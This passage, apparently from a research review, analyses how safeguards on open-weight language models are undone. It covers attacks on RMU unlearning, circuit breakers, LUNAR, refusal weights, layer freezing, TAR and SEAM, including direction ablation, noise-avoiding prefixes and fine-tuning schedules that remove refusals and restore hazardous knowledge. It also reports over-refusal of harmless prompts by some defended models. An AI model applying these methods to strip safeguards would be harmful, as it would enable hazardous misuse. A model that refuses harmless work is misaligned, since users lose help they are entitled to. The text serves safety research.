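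NPO may seem more durable than it is because it also damaged the model's general knowledge. A model that has lost 12 points of general knowledge will probably miss some biology questions for reasons unrelated to the safeguard, so this attack may be unable to restore the full score. Fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples fully restored the biology scores of all three models, so the knowledge was still easy to recover from the NPO model too. The gap between RMU and DPO is also less certain than it appears in the table, because Łucki and colleagues reached 56.1% on the DPO model in separate ablation runs, a recovery of 77%.

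The pruning attack followed Wei and colleagues' method, removing weights that mattered for hazardous text but not for MMLU. It removed 0.9% of the weights for RMU, 2.0% for NPO and 2.4% for DPO, so RMU was also the most concentrated of the three safeguards by this measure. Pruning recovered a larger share of what had been suppressed in the RMU model than in the other two, and the RMU model still scored 56.5% on MMLU afterwards.

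Another internal measurement, the logit lens, gave the opposite result. It applies a model's final output step to activations from earlier layers, to see whether an answer is already readable there. At the best layer, it scored 31.8% on the RMU model, hardly above the model's normal score of 29.9%, but 48.2% on the DPO model. This test would have ranked RMU as the most thorough safeguard, although it was the easiest to undo. The noise made the answers unreadable to both the lens and the model's later layers.

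Fine-tuning on a few examples worked almost as well as ablation against RMU, so ablation was mainly useful as evidence that the model had retained the hazardous knowledge. Ablation avoids the doubt, always present after fine-tuning on the forget set, about whether the model has relearned the material.

### Attacking without the original model

A developer could try to prevent the comparison by releasing only the unlearned model. Łucki and colleagues tested this by computing the directions from the unlearned model alone. They subtracted its activations on harmless text, which RMU leaves nearly unchanged, from its activations on hazardous questions.

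With multiple-choice questions from MMLU as the harmless text, the attack raised the RMU model's accuracy on the biology questions to 54.6%, a recovery of 72%. With Wikipedia articles, accuracy reached 52.5%, a recovery of 66%. MMLU accuracy fell from 57.1% to 53.7% with the MMLU questions and to 52.4% with the Wikipedia articles. It probably fell because hazardous questions differ from Wikipedia articles in topic and format as well as in whether they trigger the noise, so the estimated direction includes some of those differences and ablating it removes things the model needs. MMLU questions are a closer comparison because they share the multiple-choice format, and they gave better results on both measures.

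Without the original model, the attacker therefore lost about 30% of the gap and a few points of general ability. Withholding the original mattered less for the other safeguards. The NPO model reached 49.4% with Wikipedia as the comparison, compared with 45.7% in the same runs with the original model's activations. The DPO model reached 56.1% with MMLU questions as the comparison, the same as with the original model's activations, but 47.8% with Wikipedia.

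### Prompts that avoid the noise

Users see RMU's noise as a gradual collapse in the model's output. When Łucki and colleagues asked the RMU model how to protect themselves from bacteria, it began with sound advice about washing hands, then misspelled "sanitizer", and within a few lines was producing nonsense. The question is harmless, but words such as "bacteria" and "viruses" were enough to trigger the noise. The model's answer probably added more of these words as it went on, triggering more noise.

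Inside the model, the change is more abrupt, and the noise persists once triggered. In one WMDP question, activations at layer 7 looked normal until the first token of the word "virulence". From that token on, nearly all of them had cosine similarities above 0.8 with one another, whatever the later words were.

This explains why earlier prompt attacks on RMU had failed. The usual method, GCG, uses gradients to search for an adversarial suffix that makes a chosen reply more likely. By the time the model reaches the suffix, the question has already triggered the noise. The gradients also provide little guidance. Dang and colleagues show that if the activation is close to c·u for every hazardous prompt, changing a token barely alters the activation, so the gradient is close to zero. They counted this as robustness. Athalye and colleagues had described much the same condition in image classifiers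 as obfuscated gradients, and there it usually meant that the attack needed redesigning.

Łucki and colleagues redesigned the attack to put the added text before the question, where it can keep the noise from starting. Their version also gives extra weight to early tokens and tries to keep the model's internal activations close to those of the original model, as well as aiming at a particular reply. One prefix, optimised on six questions, raised accuracy on the whole biology set from 29.9% to 53.9%. Supplying the opening of a correct answer did not help at all, because the model could not recover from noise already in its activations.

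In a smaller experiment, Łucki and colleagues tested whether knowing RMU's mechanism helps an attacker choose where to alter a question's spelling. Irregular spelling can break a word into unusual tokens, which might keep it from triggering the noise. Altering the spelling at regular intervals barely changed accuracy. When they used the noise direction to place the changes where the noise began, the RMU model came within 2.2 points of the original model's score on the same altered questions. These targeted changes also raised accuracy by up to 29% on an RMU version of Mixtral, whose activations they had not used.

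Some of the prefixes with the highest test accuracy left the model writing poorly, so a person trying out attacks in a chat window could easily have missed the most successful ones. Other prefixes restored fluent conversation but produced confident errors.

### When the noise is too short

The first term of RMU's loss can fall a long way without the model losing any knowledge. To see why, split an activation on hazardous text into a signal s at right angles to u and a part of length n along u. The squared distance to the target is then

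‖h − c·u‖² = ‖s‖² + (n − c)²

Suppose the signal has length 2, c is 6.5 and n starts at zero. The distance term starts at 4 + 42.25 = 46.25. If the model learns to add noise of length 6.5 and leaves the signal unchanged, the term falls to 4, a reduction of 91%. Only the last 9% would require erasing any of the signal. This toy calculation suggests that ablation works so well against RMU because adding noise is the easy way to lower the loss.

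Now suppose the signal has length 20. The term starts at 442.25, and adding the same noise removes less than 10% of it. Activations tend to grow longer in later layers, so RMU with a fixed c should stop working at some depth. Dang and colleagues tested this in Zephyr-7B by keeping c at 6.5 and moving the target layer from 3 to 31. Unlearning worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, the activations on hazardous text started out shorter than c and grew towards it during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than c, and training didn't change their length.

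Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, sets the target's length to a multiple of the original activation's norm (five times the norm in the main experiments). Averaged over the middle and later layers, it lowered biology accuracy by a further 15.6% and cybersecurity accuracy by 9.6%. At layer 7, where ordinary RMU already works, it lowered biology accuracy from 28.8% to 23.7%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 56.8% to 55.0%.

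A method that suppresses test scores more strongly is not necessarily harder to undo. Dang and colleagues analysed robustness only against prompt attacks, so whether ablation reverses Adaptive RMU is an open question. A longer noise vector should make the jump in norm easier to notice, and ablation removes the component along a direction, whatever its length. Dang and colleagues also found that with a large c, activations on hazardous text had cosine similarities close to 1 with u. The original content could still be there, because in the toy example the whole signal remains at a cosine similarity of 0.96.

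### What the norm jump can and cannot reveal

A calculation shows why an attacker should not be able to undo RMU by shortening activations without finding a particular direction. An attacker might expect this to work because Li and colleagues suggested that RMU works by making activations longer rather than through any particular direction.

If noise of length 100 is added at right angles to a signal of length 10, the sum has length √(10² + 100²), or about 100.5. Clamping the norm of the whole vector to 10 multiplies everything by about 0.1, which leaves a signal of length about 1 and noise of length about 9.95. The norm now looks normal, but the noise is still ten times as long as the signal. Clamping only the component along the noise direction to 10 leaves the signal and the noise both at length 10. Ablation sets that component to zero and leaves the signal unchanged.

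Shortening the whole vector should accomplish even less in a real model. Models like Zephyr rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention or MLP step, so the next step would receive the same input with or without the clamp. The clamp would matter only later, because later layers' additions would be larger relative to the shortened stream.

The calculation assumes that noise and signal are at right angles, which is a reasonable approximation in thousands of dimensions. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for vectors drawn uniformly from all directions. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of Zephyr-7B, the bound implies that such a vector has a cosine similarity between −0.05 and 0.05 with any given direction at least 98.8% of the time. The bound does not strictly apply to RMU's vector u, because RMU draws each of its coordinates between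 0 and 1.

An attacker can therefore use the norm jump to find which layer to examine, but would undo the safeguard by ablating the direction. This conclusion still rests on arithmetic. Arditi and Chughtai, Łucki and colleagues, and Dang and colleagues all ablated directions, and none of them reports testing norm clamping on an RMU model.

### Choosing the vector

The direction matters a great deal to an attacker, who has to remove the one the developer picked, though Li and colleagues may be right that the developer can pick almost any vector that is large enough. Developers could try changing the direction throughout training so that there is no single one to find, but the safeguard needs a fixed direction to work. Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Zephyr-7B with a close variant of RMU. With one fixed random vector, average accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 54.4% to 26.5%.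 When they drew a new vector at every training step, accuracy fell only to 53.1% and the activations stayed almost the same as the original model's, presumably because successive steps pulled in different directions and cancelled out.

Their main experiments replace the random vector with a meaningful one, a variant they call Representational Addition. It trains the model to shift its hazardous-topic activations by a fixed amount along a direction that represents some concept, such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal. Unlearning worked about as well as with a random vector, but the concept also affected the model's other behaviour. With the truthfulness vector, Zephyr-7B's score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA in which several answers can be correct rose from 55.0% to 62.3%. With the refusal vector, Llama-3 8B refused 100% of the harmless instructions in a test set,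 up from 3.8%. Its MMLU score fell by only 1.3 points, because a multiple-choice test doesn't measure refusals.

The researchers then attacked the unlearned Zephyr models, whose original scored 63.9% on the biology questions.

| Vector used for unlearning | No attack | Directions removed | Fine-tuned on 5 forget-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.8% | 62.8% (97%) | 59.0% (87%) |
| Truthfulness | 29.7% | 62.8% (97%) | 25.3% (−13%) |
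| Sentiment | 26.5% | 63.8% (100%) | 29.1% (7%) |
| Refusal | 26.2% | 62.5% (96%) | 44.8% (49%) |

Removing directions recovered nearly everything, whichever vector training had added. This is predictable from the training target, which is the original activation plus a fixed vector, so subtracting the vector leaves the original activation. MMLU scores also rose, from between 51.7% and 55.9% before the attack to about 58% after it.

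Fine-tuning on five examples, by contrast, recovered 87% of the gap for the random vector but almost none of it for the truthfulness and sentiment vectors. A developer who tested only with brief fine-tuning could have concluded that a meaningful vector makes RMU durable. More fine-tuning would probably have removed even this protection, since Dang and colleagues report full recovery with somewhat more examples from the forget set or closely related text.

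A companion method, Representational Ablation, had the opposite weakness. It trains the model to remove the part of its hazardous-topic activations that lies along a concept direction, instead of adding to it. With the truthfulness vector, it lowered biology accuracy only to 39.8%. Removing directions recovered 61% of the lost accuracy, and fine-tuning on five examples recovered essentially all of it. So the analysis predicted the easiest attack well for the method that adds to activations, but less well for this one. Dang and colleagues accept that both methods may only mask knowledge.

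### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, extended RMU from hazardous knowledge to harmful answers in general. Refusal training teaches a model to decline at the start of a reply, so if a prompt gets the model past that point, it can go on to write the harmful answer. Zou and colleagues wanted to interrupt the answer partway through by scrambling the activations the model produces while writing it.

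Zou and colleagues considered RMU's large random vector and decided that it needed too much tuning. Their main method, representation rerouting, has no target vector. It runs the same harmful text through the original model and the one in training, and penalises the cosine similarity between their activations until it reaches zero, when the activations are at right angles. A second term keeps activations on harmless text unchanged, as in RMU, and training gradually shifts weight from the first term to the second. Llama-3 8B already refuses most harmful requests, so conversations that included the request would mostly have produced the activations that go with refusing. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the user's request and trained on the harmful reply by itself.

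"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" calls its approach "attack-agnostic". It argues that many different prompts can lead a model to a harmful answer, but the model has to pass through similar internal states to write one, so a defence that blocks those states would not need to anticipate the prompts. On harmful requests from HarmBench, the average attack success rate over ten conditions, ranging from no attack to direct manipulation of activations, fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B. On Llama, the success rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3% for attacks that write the start of the model's reply, and from 91.2% to 8.7% for an attack that steers activations towards compliance. Scores on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed.

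Rerouting should give an attacker less to look for than RMU does. RMU's loss sends the activations for all hazardous text toward one point, so a difference in means will find the shared direction. The rerouting loss only requires each new activation to be at right angles to its own original, so the activations for different texts could move in different directions. Łucki and colleagues thought this kind of approach more promising than adding noise. Training might still settle on one shared direction because it is easy to learn, so the loss alone does not rule out an ablation attack.

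Within days of the release of the code and models, the research group Confirm Labs tested them in *Breaking Circuit Breakers*. Their attack searches for a prompt that makes the protected model's activations resemble those of a version modified to comply. The result is an ordinary prompt that works without any edits to the protected model. The attack broke the circuit-breaker model easily, even when the prompt had to read as fluent text. Łucki and colleagues later used the same method as the basis for their attack on RMU.

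Confirm Labs also found that the circuit-breaker model was moderately vulnerable to a more conventional attack. Most prompt attacks search for text that makes the model begin its reply with a stock phrase of agreement, and the model resisted those. An attack succeeded when it instead targeted an opening that went straight into the content. Confirm Labs showed this on a single request, so the result is weak evidence of how often the attack works. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the model refused 38.5% of the time, up from 4% before the circuit breakers were added. Its resistance to attack may therefore come partly from greater caution about suspicious wording, which the ordinary benchmarks had not detected.

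Other attacks have further weakened the claim that circuit breakers are attack-agnostic. Zou and colleagues tested one that changes the vectors representing the input tokens, and it succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama. Anyone running an open-weight model has the access this attack requires, though Zou and colleagues described it as unrealistically strong. Simple changes to the attack later raised its success rate against circuit breakers to 100%. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that ordinary conversation can also work if the user approaches the harmful request gradually over several turns.

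None of these attacks came from examining how rerouting had changed the model. Confirm Labs had developed the activation-guided search as a general tool before using it on circuit breakers. Its success shows that the model could still produce the harmful answers, but it does not identify a component that the safeguard depends on, like the noise direction in RMU.

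## LUNAR and other safeguards held in a small part of the weights

RMU changes the MLP output matrices of three layers. *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents an unlearning method that can work by retraining only one such matrix. Where RMU makes the model write gibberish by pushing its activations towards a random vector, LUNAR moves them towards those the model produces when it says it can't answer. A user who asks about forgotten material therefore gets a fluent statement that the model lacks the information.

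### How LUNAR changes the matrix

The developer first needs reference prompts that the original model already declines. Shen and colleagues used either harmful requests or 200 questions about invented countries, creatures and laws. At the output of one layer's MLP, they computed a difference in means:

r = mean activation on the reference prompts − mean activation on the forget set

LUNAR then trains only the MLP's output matrix, so that the MLP's output a becomes a + r on the forget set and stays at a on the retain set. LUNAR uses the layer where the resulting replies most resembled an admission of ignorance and least resembled a warning about harm.

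Nothing nonlinear happens between this matrix and the output that LUNAR specifies, so finding the best new matrix is a least-squares problem. Shen and colleagues derive its exact solution to show that training should converge. The same solution reveals what the edit looks like. The output has to change by r for every forget-set token and by zero for every retain-set token. Apart from a small stabilising term, the solution therefore changes the matrix by

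ΔW = r vᵀ

Here h is the matrix's input, and v is the vector for which v·h comes closest to 1 on forget-set tokens and to 0 on retain-set tokens. The edit has rank one, with v acting as a detector that controls how much of one fixed vector, r, the layer adds. Shen and colleagues trained by gradient descent rather than solving the equation, so a real LUNAR edit should be close to rank one but not exactly rank one.

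They tested LUNAR on PISTOL, a synthetic dataset of 20 contracts between invented companies with 20 questions about each. They fine-tuned chat models on the contracts and then made them unlearn one. Their main score, ROUGE-1, is the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's reply. Llama-2-7B scored 0.007 on the forgotten contract and 0.922 on the others. A model trained on only the other contracts scored 0.341 on the missing one, because it invented dates and names that sometimes shared words with the right answer. LUNAR's score is much lower because its model declines to answer, so the score isn't evidence that the model knows less than one that never saw the contract.

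### The reverse-direction test

Shen and colleagues then attacked their own method. An attacker might skip a single edited layer, so they used a version of LUNAR that edits several layers (three in Llama-2-7B). In the reverse-direction attack, the attacker knows which layers were edited and the exact vectors, and subtracts r from the activations at each of those layers. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores on the forgotten contract.

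| Attack | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.007 | 0.060 | 0.012 |
| Skipping the edited layers | 0.117 | 0.150 | 0.115 |
| Subtracting r | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.160 |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 0.167 | 0.060 | 0.000 |
| Paraphrasing the questions | 0.019 | 0.036 | 0.025 |

Subtracting the vector r recovered nothing from two of the models and little from the third, although it ought to have been the strongest attack. Shen and colleagues suggest that a model declines to answer across a wide region of activation space, whereas recalling a fact requires a precise activation. Training stops before every forget-set activation has moved by exactly r, so subtracting r doesn't return them to their original values, and even a small error can make the model get a date or an address wrong.

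This could explain wrong answers, but it doesn't fit the scores very well. A model that has stopped declining to answer and gets the facts wrong should still match a few words by luck, as Llama-2-7B did with the edited layers skipped. Scores of exactly zero suggest that the model was still declining or was writing nonsense. On Llama-2-7B, the attack with full knowledge of the edit also did worse than paraphrasing the questions, which requires no access to the weights. Athalye and colleagues saw a similar pattern in image classifiers and took it as a sign that the stronger attack was failing for a technical reason.

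### Finding and removing the edit

In 2026, a researcher on a short training project posted an informal red-team test of LUNAR's single-layer version, using Llama-2-7B and the same synthetic contracts. The researcher initially suspected that one edited matrix would be easy to get around, because the rest of the network still worked as before.

With both sets of weights, the researcher could subtract one matrix from the other and decompose the change, which was almost rank one. Removing its top direction from the layer's output raised accuracy on the forgotten contract from about 0.05 to 1.00. Someone who has the original weights doesn't need this attack, since they can run the original model. Restoring the old matrix would also have fully undone the forgetting, because LUNAR had changed nothing else. The result is informative because removing one direction was enough, as the least-squares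 solution implies.

An attack that uses only the unlearned model is a much better test. At each of the 32 layers, the researcher subtracted the mean activation on questions the model answered from the mean activation on forget-set questions it declined. The difference was by far the largest at layer 22, the one LUNAR had edited, so the attack didn't require knowing the layer in advance. The direction of the difference at that layer had a cosine similarity of 0.988 to the direction found in the weights, and removing the layer 22 difference direction raised accuracy to 0.45. If the original model's accuracy was 1.00, this attack recovered about 42% of the accuracy lost to unlearning.

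A similarity of 0.988 still means an angle of about 9 degrees. Ablating along a direction that far off leaves about 15% of the added vector in place and removes some of what the model needs. The attack also worked only at a moderate strength. When the researcher removed more, the text became garbled, and when they removed less, the answers were plausible but wrong. Shen and colleagues may therefore be right that recall needs precise activations, even though their reverse-direction result understates what an attacker can recover.

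The idea may have failed for Shen and colleagues and worked here for several reasons. First, subtracting a vector differs from ablating its direction. Suppose that, because training was imperfect, the edit adds 0.7r to one token and 1.1r to another. Subtracting r leaves −0.3r in the first and 0.1r in the second. Ablating along r removes the edit's entire contribution from both, though it also removes any part of the original activation that lay along r. The choice of direction may also matter, since Shen and colleagues subtracted the vector they had intended to add, while the red-team test measured what training had actually added. They also edited several layers, so errors could build up as later edited layers received input already shifted by earlier edits. The red-team test didn't include a version with several edited layers, and neither set of results distinguishes between these explanations.

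The test is also small. If the forget set was a single contract, as in Shen and colleagues' tests, an accuracy of 0.45 means nine correct answers out of 20, and the post reports no repeated runs. The contracts are also invented, and the model had learned them in recent fine-tuning. Knowledge from pretraining may be more spread out and harder to restore this way.

### Training around the edit

The same researcher also used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, to recover the answers. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Here the grader compared each answer with the true one. The unlearned model was right about 5% of the time on a single try, but for about 30% of the questions at least one of 16 tries was correct, so there were correct answers to reward. After five passes through the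 data, single-try accuracy had risen to 60%.

Training did this without undoing the edit. Most of the changes were in layers before the edited one, and they shifted the activations so that the model could answer without triggering the redirection. This may have worked because the edited matrix adds r in proportion to v·h. If earlier layers change h until v·h is close to zero, the edit adds almost nothing, even though the matrix is unchanged.

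The location of the changes is weaker evidence than it seems. About two thirds of the model's layers come before layer 22, so changes spread evenly over the network would also have fallen mostly there, and the post gives no figures to compare with an even spread. The grader also has the right answers, and many of them are short, such as a number of days or a choice between seller and customer, so a model could discover some by guessing and being rewarded. Running the same training on a model that had never seen the contract would show how much of the 0.60 comes from guessing, but the post reports no such control. Removing the direction avoids this problem because it uses no answers.

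### Refusal in a small share of the weights

LUNAR puts the safeguard in one matrix by design. Ordinary refusal training doesn't restrict the safeguard to one place, but Wei and colleagues found that it also depends on a small part of the model. To find that part in the Llama-2 chat models, they multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss on a given text. This estimates how much worse the model would predict the text if that weight were zero. They then selected the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers.

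Wei and colleagues had to exclude the weights that ordinary answers need to keep the model accurate. They also ranked the output directions of each matrix, which has up to 4,096. Removing only the direction most important for refusals reduced average accuracy on six ordinary tests from 0.58 to 0.38. When they first set aside the 96 directions most important for ordinary answers, they could remove the top six for refusals and keep accuracy at 0.58. The model then stopped refusing 71% of harmful requests, or 97% when an adversarial suffix was added to the request.

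Looking for parts of the model that recognise harmful requests worked less well. More than half of the attention heads contained enough information for a classifier to separate harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But for the same loss of general ability, removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers weakened refusal less than removing the selected weights did, so an attacker who relied on the classifiers would have removed the wrong parts.

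These results suggest that freezing the weights refusal depends on might protect it. Defenders cannot enforce this on an open-weight model, because the attacker chooses which weights to train, but a company that offers fine-tuning as a service can. Freezing also tests whether an attack has to change the weights that the analysis identified.

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B chat on harmless instructions while freezing the weights that ranked highest for safety. With 100 training examples and nothing frozen, the model stopped refusing 94% of harmful requests. The figure was still 94% with 48% of the weights frozen, and 89% with 67% frozen. Freezing made a clear difference only with ten examples, when freezing 67% of the weights reduced the figure from 53% to 23%. The safety-critical weights are so sparse that fine-tuning can bypass them by changing the many other weights.

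Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, agree that safety is easy to remove but reach a different conclusion about freezing. They looked for whole neurons and input channels instead of individual weights. Removing 1.3% of these units from Llama-2-7B chat raised the average attack success rate from 10% to 66% and reduced general ability only slightly. But when they froze 7.5% of the model's components, the model stayed safe while being fine-tuned for new tasks. Freezing whole units may leave fewer ways for fine-tuning to bypass the frozen parts than freezing scattered weights does. The amount and kind of training data could also explain the disagreement, because freezing has worked much better against mild fine-tuning than against a determined attack.

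### What happens when the layers are frozen

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) identified a band of middle layers that a model needs to tell malicious requests from normal ones, and found that freezing these entire layers during fine-tuning preserved most of the model's safety. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (October 2026) point out that those experiments used ordinary or backdoored training data. They tested layer freezing on six models against an attacker who knows which layers are frozen and trains on harmful requests and answers.

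The researchers first looked for where in the model an unrestricted attack disables refusal. They fine-tuned each model on 100 harmful examples, which eliminated nearly all refusals. They then ran the original and attacked models side by side on the same text and replaced the attacked model's activations at one layer with the original's, repeating this for every new token. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing them at layer 12 restored at most 5% of refusals, but at layer 15 the model refused 77% to 91% of harmful requests. The boundary was sharp and similar across repeated runs.

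Freezing every layer up to that point did not preserve refusal. When Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B, more than half the network, and repeated the attack, the model refused at most 1% of harmful requests. The recovery point, the layer at which original activations restored refusal, moved from 15 to 27 or 28. It stayed at 15 when they froze only layers 0 to 5, so the attack moved only when the layers it had been using were frozen. The weight changes also became more concentrated as more of the network was frozen. With layers 0 to 27 frozen, the total size of the weight change was 55% of that in the unrestricted attack, but the average change to each matrix the attacker could still train was 57% larger. In the other five models, refusal also stayed near zero, and the recovery point lay above the frozen layers. Freezing the bands published in *Safety Layers in Aligned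 Large Language Models* protected refusal no better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere.

Restoring refusal from layer 15 shows that the first attack did its decisive damage by that depth, but not whether an attack could succeed elsewhere. Finding one place where a safeguard breaks makes it easy to remove, but defending it also requires knowing that there isn't another. When Lee and colleagues left only the four lowest layers open to training, the attack still reduced refusal to 32% or less in all six models.

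Freezing still gave some protection. Llama Guard rated fewer answers unsafe after the restricted attack than after the unrestricted one. In OLMo-2-13B, the unsafe share fell from about 90% to between 23% and 63%, depending on the run. Many of these models no longer wrote a standard refusal but repeated the request and called it illegal or unethical. Counting only refusals therefore understates the defence's effect, at least for some models.

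Freezing also worked against small amounts of harmful data. With five harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B still refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests if its first 18 layers were frozen, compared with at most 5% without freezing. The protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. In a training set of 100 examples, the refusal rate stayed between 74% and 92% when 5% of the examples were harmful and the rest ordinary, but fell to between 8% and 14% when 15% were harmful. Freezing could therefore help a company whose customers upload a few harmful examples by accident, but an attacker can use more.

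### Removing an attacker's own edit

An attack that makes only a small edit to the weights can also be easy for the defender to remove. A defender with the original weights can subtract them from the attacked model's weights and decompose the difference, just as an attacker can with LUNAR. Lee and colleagues tried this on fine-tuning attacks that changed only the attention matrices. Removing the top two singular directions of the weight change restored refusal rates to 76–100% in four models, while removing two random directions never raised them above 26%.

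The repair's success depended on how the attacker had trained the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the repair normally restored 99% of the original refusal rate. This fell to 74% when the attacker also changed the MLP matrices, and to 35% with eight passes through the training data instead of three. Neither change was designed to defeat the repair. Lee and colleagues then added a penalty to the attack for concentrating its weight changes in one direction. This reduced the top two directions' share of the weight change's energy (the sum of its squared singular values) from about 60% to 15%. The attack still removed refusal, and the repair recovered none of it.

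A defender could try to detect such attacks by measuring how widely a weight change is spread. This measure easily distinguished the deliberately spread attack from 75 harmless fine-tunes. But with a threshold set to flag 5% of harmless fine-tunes, it detected only three of 14 cases in which the repair had failed. Ten of the 11 missed cases came from ordinary fine-tuning, with no attempt to spread the change.

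## TAR and SEAM: defences against fine-tuning tested by removing a direction

Freezing layers failed as a defence because the attacker's training worked around the frozen layers. A more ambitious defence is to release weights that make harmful training go badly however it changes the network. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), by Tamirisa and colleagues, trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, under which an attacker can still train the model, but the training ruins it.

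### TAR's simulated attacks

TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, this is an unlearning method similar to RMU. Training then runs in two nested loops. In the inner loop, a copy of the model goes through a simulated attack, typically 64 steps of fine-tuning. The outer loop measures how harmful the attacked copy has become, and adjusts the weights of the model itself so that the same attack would achieve less. The quantity to minimise is

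λ₁ × average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. L_retain penalises poor predictions on ordinary text and changes in the model's activations on that text.

Computing the exact gradient of the first term would require tracing how every weight affects all 64 steps of the attack, which is impractical. TAR therefore writes the attacked weights as θ + Δ, where Δ is the change made by the attack, and treats Δ as a constant. It computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to θ, ignoring that changing θ would also change Δ.

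The choice of L_TR mattered a lot. Tamirisa and colleagues tried maximising the attacker's own loss, but the model learned to make the loss explode in the first few steps, and the simulated attacker then recovered. They switched to making the attacked copy's predictions as uncertain as possible, which eventually held the attacker back throughout its run. In the version of TAR that protects refusal, L_TR rewards the attacked copy for preferring refusals to harmful answers.

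The TAR paper tested the knowledge version on Llama-3-8B with 26 fine-tuning attacks. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions averaged 35.2% afterwards, compared with 64.9% for RMU and 70.5% for the unprotected model. This average overstates the defence's strength, because an attacker needs only the best attack. Most attacks left accuracy near 25%, but four raised it to 60% or more, and the best reached 68%. The average attack recovered 17% of the accuracy that TAR had removed, and the best recovered 94%. TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

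The refusal version was a much weaker defence. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

### SEAM's coupled gradients

SEAM works on the gradients that an attacker would follow. Let g_h be the gradient of the model's loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of its loss on ordinary ones. SEAM adds their cosine similarity to the training loss:

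L_SD = (g_h · g_b) / (‖g_h‖ ‖g_b‖)

Lowering this term pushes the two gradients toward opposite directions. An attacker who takes a small step of size η down the harmful loss reduces it by about η‖g_h‖² and changes the ordinary loss by about −η(g_h · g_b). If the harmful gradient has length 2, the ordinary gradient has length 1, and their cosine similarity is −0.5, their dot product is −1. A step of size 0.1 then lowers the harmful loss by about 0.4 and raises the ordinary loss by about 0.1. If the gradients stay opposed, hundreds of such steps should make the model useless.

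Two further terms support this one. The first raises the loss on harmful answers before release, so that an attacker has to reduce it by more. The second trains the model on refusals in order to keep its behaviour stable.

Wang and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B by fine-tuning it on 1,000 harmful examples at five strengths. The undefended model's harmfulness score rose from 5% to between 47% and 80%. With SEAM, the score never exceeded 5.5%. Under the strongest attacks, the SEAM model's average accuracy on general benchmarks fell from about 51% to 26%, and its output became strings of "to", "the" and punctuation. Retraining a damaged model on 10,000 examples did not restore it. Fine-tuning a SEAM model for harmless tasks still worked about as well as it did without SEAM.

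They also plotted the gradients from harmful and ordinary data in two dimensions. The two sets overlapped in the undefended model but pointed in opposing directions in the SEAM model, as the loss was designed to ensure. This is a reasonable internal explanation of why fine-tuning fails, but it is only relevant to attacks that follow gradients.

### Small changes that overturned the durability claims

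Tamirisa and colleagues claimed in an early version of the TAR paper that the safeguard withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but in the conference version they claim only hundreds. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed that even defences that had passed their developers' tests could be broken easily. They tested TAR's biosecurity model and RepNoise, which tries to turn a model's activations on harmful material into random noise, using only the fine-tuning attacks that both defences were meant to resist.

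The simplest change was to run the same attack again. The original RepNoise tests always presented the training data in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled it and repeated each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run produced a model about as harmful as an attacked model without RepNoise. They then repeated three of the published attacks on TAR. Two had reportedly failed completely and the third had reached about 45%, but the best of five runs exceeded 60% on the WMDP biology questions for all three. The published results lay within the range of the reruns, but they gave little indication of what a persistent attacker could achieve.

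Replacing the original training code with a widely used library made the attacks stronger and more consistent. Attacking the first released version of TAR's model didn't even require training. The model scored at chance under the usual test format, but above 45% when evaluators put the same questions into its chat template and read its full answers.

One attack on TAR came from an analysis of the defence. It is the clearest case here of an explanation preceding a successful attack. To find out why some published attacks were still unreliable, Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss during fine-tuning. The loss spiked in the first few steps, where the gradients were enormous. They suspected that these gradients caused huge weight updates that wrecked the model before it could learn anything. To avoid this, they raised the learning rate more slowly at the start of training and let it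 decline later. The spike mostly disappeared, the loss fell smoothly, and the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy every time.

The spike resembles a failure that Tamirisa and colleagues saw in their own experiments and changed their loss to avoid. The change evidently did not remove this failure from the released model. Qi and colleagues altered both the start and the end of the learning-rate schedule, so their result doesn't establish that the slower start was the cause. Still, the prediction was specific and could have failed.

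With the same gentler schedule, fine-tuning on TAR's retain set, which contains none of the suppressed material, also restored much of the accuracy on hazardous questions. RepNoise lost much of its protection after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, so neither defence had removed the harmful capability it was meant to remove.

### Removing a direction instead of training

All these attacks still train the model, and both TAR and SEAM rest on the assumption that an attacker must. Tamirisa and colleagues say they consider only fine-tuning. That focus makes sense when an attacker has to teach the model something new, but a model that has merely learned to refuse can already do what the attacker wants. An edit that stops it from refusing requires no training, so it avoids both the gradients that SEAM turned against each other and the training runs that TAR simulated.

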